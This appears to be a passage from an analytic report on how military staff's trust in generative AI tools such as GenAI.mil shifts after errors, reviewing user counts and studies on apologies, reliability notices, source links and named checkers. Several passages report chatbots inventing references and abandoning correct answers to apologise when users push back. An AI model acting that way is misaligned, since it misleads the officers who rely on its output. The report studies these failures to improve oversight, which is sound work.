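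How this pressure changes the response to an error is conjecture. It might reduce disuse, because an officer who has to keep using the tool will see its later successes and may regain some trust. It might also lead officers to use the tool without benefiting from it. For example, a planner might generate a paragraph so that the section can report using AI, then delete it and write another. When short of time, the same planner might paste the paragraph in without reading it. The platform's user count would include the officer in all three cases.

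Personal accountability could also lead officers either to check a model's output more carefully or to stop using it. An officer who has signed for one false reference may check every reference from then on, or may write them all by hand. The choice probably depends largely on what the commander punishes. If the officer's duty is to show that someone checked the draft, the safest course is to check it. If any error in a signed order brings a reprimand, and the commander treats errors made with AI as less excusable than others, the safest course may be to avoid the tool. A signature may also have little effect when many people handle a document, as with the report on the Chinese ship.

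Professional pride could reinforce the choice to work by hand. Several test pilots thought Auto-GCAS would benefit their colleagues but said they did not need it themselves. Koltai and colleagues note that this attitude could lead to disuse. No system error had prompted it, so a planner with the same attitude might treat a language model's first false reference as confirmation of an earlier decision to work by hand.

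Frequent changes of post could erase what a unit has learned about a tool. US officers commonly change jobs every two or three years. Suppose all 12 members of a plans section know that a model gets march timings wrong, and a third of the section leaves each year. After two years, only about five of the 12 remain. Their replacements may arrive with high initial trust and make the same mistakes. But turnover would also remove outdated doubts, which helps if the developer has since fixed the timings. No study described here tested either effect.

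### What GenAI.mil's user numbers can show

GenAI.mil kept growing through 2026, while its models still sometimes produced made-up information. Kelley reported almost 1.7 million users at the start of July (*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). In late September, Graham reported more than 2 million users in one week.

*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, who told a conference on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had ever used the platform. That total is hard to reconcile with figures from the same months showing 2 million users in a single week. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, or the two counts may have treated people and accounts differently.

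Mazol also said that about half a million people seemed to use generative AI almost every day. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) had reported 1.5 million daily users. A few days later, Hale gave the same figure for workers who used the platform, without saying "daily". The figure probably refers to all users.

The starting number of users is also uncertain. Constantin says there were 80,000 users at the December launch. Mazol gave the same number for everyone in the department who was using generative AI when the Trump administration took office. The department relied on models developed in-house at that time.

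If 2 million of 3 million people used the platform in one week, at most 1 million could have tried it and stopped by then, and many of the other million had probably never opened it. These figures suggest that errors have not driven most military users away altogether.

Total user counts cannot show what happened to the users who saw errors, because new users can replace those who leave. Suppose the platform had 1.7 million users in July and 2 million in September. Those totals would be the same whether 300,000 people joined and nobody left, or 700,000 joined and 400,000 left after seeing the model invent something.

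The user count also stays the same when continuing users change how they use the model. One officer might stop asking for references and use the model only for grammar, while another begins checking every line. A third might check carefully in June but paste in whole paragraphs by September. Since ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, someone who abandoned Gemini over a fabrication could also move to another model on the platform and still count as a GenAI.mil user.

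Harper reports that, according to a senior official, the workforce had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents, programs that carry out a series of steps for their user. That total does not show how many agents people still used, or how many they stopped using after a bad result.

To measure the effect of errors, the Pentagon would need to follow the same people over time and know when each person noticed an error. Suppose users request 30 references a month from the model before reporting a false one and 18 a month afterwards. Over the same period, similar users who reported no error go from 30 to 27, perhaps because an exercise ended. Subtracting that drop of 3 from the first group's drop of 12 leaves about 9 fewer requests a month due to the error. This estimate could still be wrong, because people who report errors probably check more than others to begin with. The comparison also would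 not show what users do with the text after copying it into a document.

Outsiders are badly placed to study military users. Anthropic officials told Washington Technology that the company had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools. The same article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring the tools' effects on its users.

### The case that military users accept too much

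The article in Washington Technology argues that overreliance is a larger danger than disuse. On this view, the rapid adoption of commercial AI could weaken the military's ability to tell fact from fiction, because people who rely on a model gradually lose the habit of judging its answers. Admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's commander for transformation, has similarly said that users must remain able to critique what AI shows them.

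Much of the research behind this argument is civilian. Wharton researchers found that people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results and followed the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's default manner made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, models also make different people's writing more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a co-author, says this removes signs of who the author is, which readers need to judge information.

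The Wharton finding matters most here because it suggests that recognising an error may not be enough to reduce reliance. Jones and colleagues' experiments partly support this. Feedback made students less willing to follow an adviser that had always been wrong, but most students in the first experiment still followed it.

Military users can trust a machine too much even when they are trained to be sceptical. Three of 15 test pilots said that Auto-GCAS, a system that automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground to prevent a crash, would change the way they flew, and one said he was more comfortable flying lower with it. The pilots disagreed about a display of two arrowheads that move towards each other as the system prepares to act. Some valued the warning because it gives a pilot time to pull up without the system's help. Others feared that pilots would use the arrowheads to judge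 how close to the ground they could safely go. Ho and colleagues later found that the display could change how pilots flew in regular service.

The near-boarding of the Chinese ship fits this argument better than any known military case fits the opposite one. But comparing known cases unfairly favours this argument, because too much acceptance can produce an incident that officials investigate and reporters describe, while the harm from refusing a useful tool is easily missed. For example, if a staff refuses a tool because it gave a false citation months earlier, an order may go out three hours later than it could have, and nobody will trace the delay to that citation.

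For orders and intelligence reports, accepting a language model's output too readily is plausibly a larger danger than using the model too little. The most harmful errors in staff work are often hard to recognise, and accepting one can do far more harm than writing a paragraph by hand. Nobody has measured how often either mistake occurs. For routine paperwork, where errors are easy to correct, using the model too little may well do more harm.

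## What restores well-placed reliance after an error

A military staff may too readily accept the unit boundaries a language model proposes, yet use the model too little for routine paperwork. Raising overall trust in the model after an error would help with the paperwork but make reliance on its boundaries more dangerous. Trust repair should therefore bring reliance for each task to the level the model's performance on that task justifies, which for some tasks means less trust than before the error.

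Suppose an officer expects 90% of a model's grammar corrections and 90% of its paragraph references to be right, but in fact 95% of the corrections and 50% of the references are. After finding a false reference, the officer lowers both expectations to 60%. A message that restored both to 90% would look like a success in a study that measured only trust, but the officer would again expect far too many references to be right. A better repair would raise the expectation for grammar corrections to 95% and lower the one for references further, to 50%.

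What users do with the output gives a more direct test:

discrimination = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

If a measure raises both shares by ten points, users have become more agreeable but no better at telling right from wrong.

Bell, a commander whose unit trained at Fort Polk in April 2026, told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI tools were not good for developing courses of action but could test them and speed up orders. His unit seems to have been the brigade whose captains wrote about their errors, and those captains say their plans officer never asked AI for courses of action. If so, the unit's low trust in AI for that task may come more from principle than from having tried it.

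### Letting users change the output

People who cannot change an algorithm's forecasts have to accept its errors. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the follow-up to the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they had some control over its forecasts. Participants first learned the model's average error (17.5 percentiles in the student task), then made 20 forecasts for money. Most chose between using their own forecasts and using the model's, with different rules about whether and how they could change the model's forecasts. The table shows how many chose the model.

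| Study | Participants | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Any change to 10 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, students' test scores | 288 in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 2, airline passengers | 1,040 online workers | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| 3, students' test scores | 816 online workers | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | Not tested |

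Letting people move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles helped about as much as letting them move it by up to 10. Those with the 10-percentile limit changed the forecasts by only about 5 percentiles on average.

Whether changing the model's forecasts reduces accuracy depends on how large the changes can be. In Study 4, 818 online workers made ten forecasts using an assigned method, then chose a method for ten more. In the first round, people who could change the model's forecasts freely made larger errors than people who had to accept them. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who made limited changes, 18.2 for those who accepted the model's forecasts, 20.3 for those who changed them freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. People chose their second-round methods, so skill may explain part of the gap. But small changes seem to have had almost no effect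 on accuracy, and even free changes reduced it much less than ignoring the model did.

Letting people change forecasts by any amount could also cancel the benefit. In Study 2, people who could make such changes to ten forecasts chose the model far more often than those who could change none, but performed no better.

Being able to change the model's forecasts also made people less sensitive to bad news about their accuracy. Participants in Study 4 rated their satisfaction and confidence before and after learning how large their errors had been. Only those who had been forced to accept the model's forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts were, if anything, the most accurate. People who had been able to make changes were also more likely to accept the model's forecasts unaltered in the next round (30%, compared with 12%). This helped them because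 the model was more accurate than they were. With a tool less accurate than its users, the same tolerance would be misplaced.

A staff officer can already rewrite any sentence a language model produces, so this remedy is largely in place. Limiting those changes would make little sense, since a half-corrected paragraph reference is still false. Officers also often have information the model lacks, such as which vehicles are in the workshop. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced errors but small ones did not help. But officers may mistake editing for checking. An officer who rewords three sentences of an annex may feel responsible for it and trust it more without having checked the boundary.

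### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

A message from the machine can restore trust by changing what the user believes about the cause of an error. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives four typical messages from a robot that has delivered to the wrong room. In a short explanation, the robot says it mixed up the room numbers. In a long one, it says a smudge on its cameras caused the error and a staff member has cleaned the lens. In the third message, it apologizes and promises not to repeat the mistake, and in the fourth it denies responsibility. Only the long explanation gives the user a reason to expect better deliveries, and that reason is sound only if someone has cleaned the lens.

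Experiments on what a machine should say after an error have had mixed results. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which apologies that accepted the blame restored more trust than denials, and a denial could be worse than saying nothing. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation attributed the error to outside causes. The results may differ because of how human the machine seems. Kim and Song found that human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, and machine-like ones by blaming their surroundings. It is unclear which result applies to a chatbot, since it is software that writes like a person.

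Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations over several failures, and none fully restored trust. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, these messages become less effective as failures accumulate, and trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs. A language model's promise never to invent a reference again would probably not carry over to later conversations.

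In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 online participants short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user pointed it out. Participants then chose between two apologies. Each apology was one of three types: a bare one that said only "I'm sorry", an empathic one that acknowledged the harm, or an explanatory one that gave a cause. In one conversation, the chatbot had invented an article about mindfulness, and the explanatory apology was that the chatbot produced text from patterns in its training data without checking it.

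Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, but for the invented article no apology was clearly more popular than another. They were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented article than after a wrong reservation time. When they described their reactions to the invented article in their own words, about 20% said their trust would depend on how the chatbot performed in future, 18% expressed distrust and 15% expected to change how they used it.

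The study measured which apology people liked, not what they did afterwards, and it had no condition without an apology. It also shows how an apology could do harm. Every apology for the invented article came with a new reference, and Alice replied that the reference sounded right and thanked the chatbot. The researchers had used a real article for the new reference, but a chatbot in actual use could invent the second reference as easily as the first.

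An apology is evidence of better performance only if reliable tools are more likely to apologise than unreliable ones. If both are equally likely to apologise, an officer who expected 43% of a model's references to be false should still expect 43% after the apology. The explanatory apology in the mindfulness example is more useful than the bare one because it gives a reason to check every reference, though that is also a reason to trust the model less.

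Chatbots may also apologise when they were right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models changed their answers when users challenged them. An officer who remembers an old edition of a manual might object to a correct reference, and the chatbot might then apologise and give a wrong one. It would do better to deny the error and quote the passage from the current edition.

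An apology does not show that a model will act differently next time. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tested language models that played several rounds of a game with each other, in which they could cooperate, apologise and pay compensation. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation often accompanied cooperation by both sides, but in other cases both sides kept refusing to cooperate after an apology. No human users took part, so the study does not show how people respond to a model's apology.

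In earlier experiments with the camouflaged-soldier slides, explaining the aid's errors could restore trust whether or not that trust was warranted. A message about one error seems safest when it identifies the other outputs affected by the same cause.

### Telling users how reliable each kind of output is

Users could also learn the tool's error rate directly, instead of inferring it from the few errors they notice. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested this in 2009 with a simulated device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies a friend, but if there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. Bryant (2009) summarises the experiments for Canada's defence research agency in *Combat Identification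 (15au)*.

The chance that someone who doesn't reply is an enemy depends on how many friends can reply. Suppose a soldier meets 40 friends and 40 enemies. If 30 of the friends have working transponders, the soldier gets no reply from 10 friends and 40 enemies, so 80% of those who don't reply are enemies. If only 20 friends can reply, the share falls to 67%, and the soldier should be slower to shoot when there is no reply.

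Wang and colleagues recorded how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends. From these rates they calculated how ready each participant was to shoot, and compared this with the best level for an aid of that reliability to see whether the participant relied on the aid too much or too little. This is a better measure than a trust questionnaire because it compares behaviour with the reliance that the aid's reliability justified.

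Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability. Telling them its true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance. Their trust was related to both their beliefs about the aid's reliability and their reliance on it, but those beliefs and reliance were only weakly related to each other. Telling users how reliable an aid is may therefore change their reliance little if it doesn't affect their trust.

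How an aid displays its reliability also affects how well people use it. In a further experiment, participants told friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its answer and its reliability appeared together. For a language model, this suggests that a warning beside a paragraph reference would work better than a general notice at the bottom of the screen.

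Telling people about a tool's faults can also make them follow those faults. In an e-mail quoted in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands described later work on an automatic target detector that classified targets with a bias. Participants who knew of the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias, so following it may often have helped. But knowing about the bias evidently did not lead them to correct for it.

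A single accuracy figure for a whole language model would mislead users. A notice that gave only the 75% average for the three tasks in the first section's invented table would restore too much trust in the model's references and leave users with too little trust in its grammar.

Headquarters would therefore need an error rate for each task, and small tests give only rough estimates. A section that checks 30 references and finds none false cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. If it checks 100 and finds 10 false, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. The section would have to repeat the test when the model or the documents it uses changed. Even with an exact rate, an officer would not know which references were false and would still have to check them in the manual.

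### Links to the source passage

A link beside a statement makes that check faster. In the earlier example, where using the tool lost 2 minutes on each citation, a link that cut 4 minutes from the check would save 2 minutes instead. It would also expose invented sources, the error that Fort Leavenworth's doctrine writers meet most often. One of them gave Task & Purpose the example of a 1994 *Military Review* article by a Colonel Jones that turns out not to exist.

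Kim and colleagues tested whether people use such links. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions online, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, both, or neither. The next table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

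| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Links | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| Both | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

(Discrimination was negative without links because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.)

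Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its figures put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted the contradictory explanations less often than the consistent ones, but still 70% of the time. Links without explanations improved reliance, increasing acceptance of right answers and reducing acceptance of wrong ones.

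Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on all four questions that offered them. Participants were no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong than when it was right, so they were not singling out the answers that most needed checking. In a smaller study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud for the researchers, and they opened links 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the experiment. Officers might likewise check more when they expect somebody to ask about it.

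When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer only 37% of the time when they opened a link, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't open them and 20% when they had no links. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. They may already have been more careful, so the links may have helped less than these figures suggest.

Links also raised confidence where it was misplaced. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing else, participants rated their confidence in their final answer at 4.9 out of 7. When it added links, the rating rose to 5.4, although 68% of the participants who saw them had accepted the wrong answer. Some wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Links can therefore restore unwarranted trust in the tool among people who don't open them.

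The best format also depends on how accurate the model is. If people responded to a better model as they did to Theta, links alone would lead to more right answers than links with an explanation only if the model was right less than about 57% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, users would be right 74% of the time with links and an explanation, and 69% of the time with links alone. In both cases they would do worse than the model, mainly because they would reject so many of its correct answers.

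All of Theta's links worked, but some tools give links that fail. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested links from AI research agents and found that only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, compared with 19% of Llama 4 Maverick's and 16% of OSS-120B's. Some failed because of paywalls or blocked access, so a failed link does not prove that the model invented the source. Even a working link gives little assurance, because the page may not support the statement it is cited for.

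Source links would help a staff most with doctrine references and control measures, which can be checked by reading one passage. They cannot reveal a task missing from a summary, because there is no statement to link. They also would not expose a bad inference from accurate documents, which may have been the error about the Chinese ship.

### Named people to check each kind of product

If most users won't check a model's output, a headquarters can assign people to do it. In their Modern War Institute article, the three captains from Fort Polk call for "named validators by product class". For example, one officer might check warning orders and another might check timelines. The captains also want one authoritative copy of the plan and a record of which version is current. Without these, a checker could approve an annex that matches yesterday's boundaries.

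The captains even say that a brigade that adopts AI without these arrangements is worse off than one that does not adopt it at all, but this claim is untested. Their section chiefs caught serious errors, but the captains did not compare brigades with and without named checkers, or compare how many errors got through under each system.

Naming one person to check every warning order could work. The named checker could not suppose that somebody else had done it, as everyone who handled the report on the Chinese ship could. The checker will also see more of the model's errors than any one drafter, and can learn which facts it tends to get wrong. If the checker tells drafters about these errors, they get the confirmed feedback that students in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed before a bad record changed their behaviour.

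Dividing the work by product may not be the best choice, however, because catching all the errors in one order can take different kinds of knowledge. The person responsible for orders might notice reversed phase lines but not know that an engineer company has two vehicles in the workshop. Dividing the work by type of fact would send every bridging task to the engineer and every march timing to someone who knows how a convoy moves, but more people would have to handle each order.

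Naming a checker could also make the drafter careless. Suppose the drafter catches 60% of the model's errors and the checker catches 80% of the rest, so 8% get through. If the drafter stops checking because the checker will do it, 20% get through. The checker would have to catch 92% of the errors alone to keep that figure at 8%.

People who see only the finished orders might then credit the tool for the checker's work. A commander who sees only corrected orders could conclude that the model has improved and give the checker other duties. A log of corrections, sorted by type of error, would make that mistake less likely and provide some of the figures needed to tell users how reliable each kind of output is.

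A brigade could test the proposal during an exercise by planting errors in AI drafts, such as a false control measure or a wrong travel time. Some drafts would go to named checkers and others through the usual review. An umpire would remove any planted errors the reviewers missed before the orders went out. The brigade could compare how many errors each method caught and how long it took, and then see whether drafters who learned of the errors checked the same kinds of facts in their next order.
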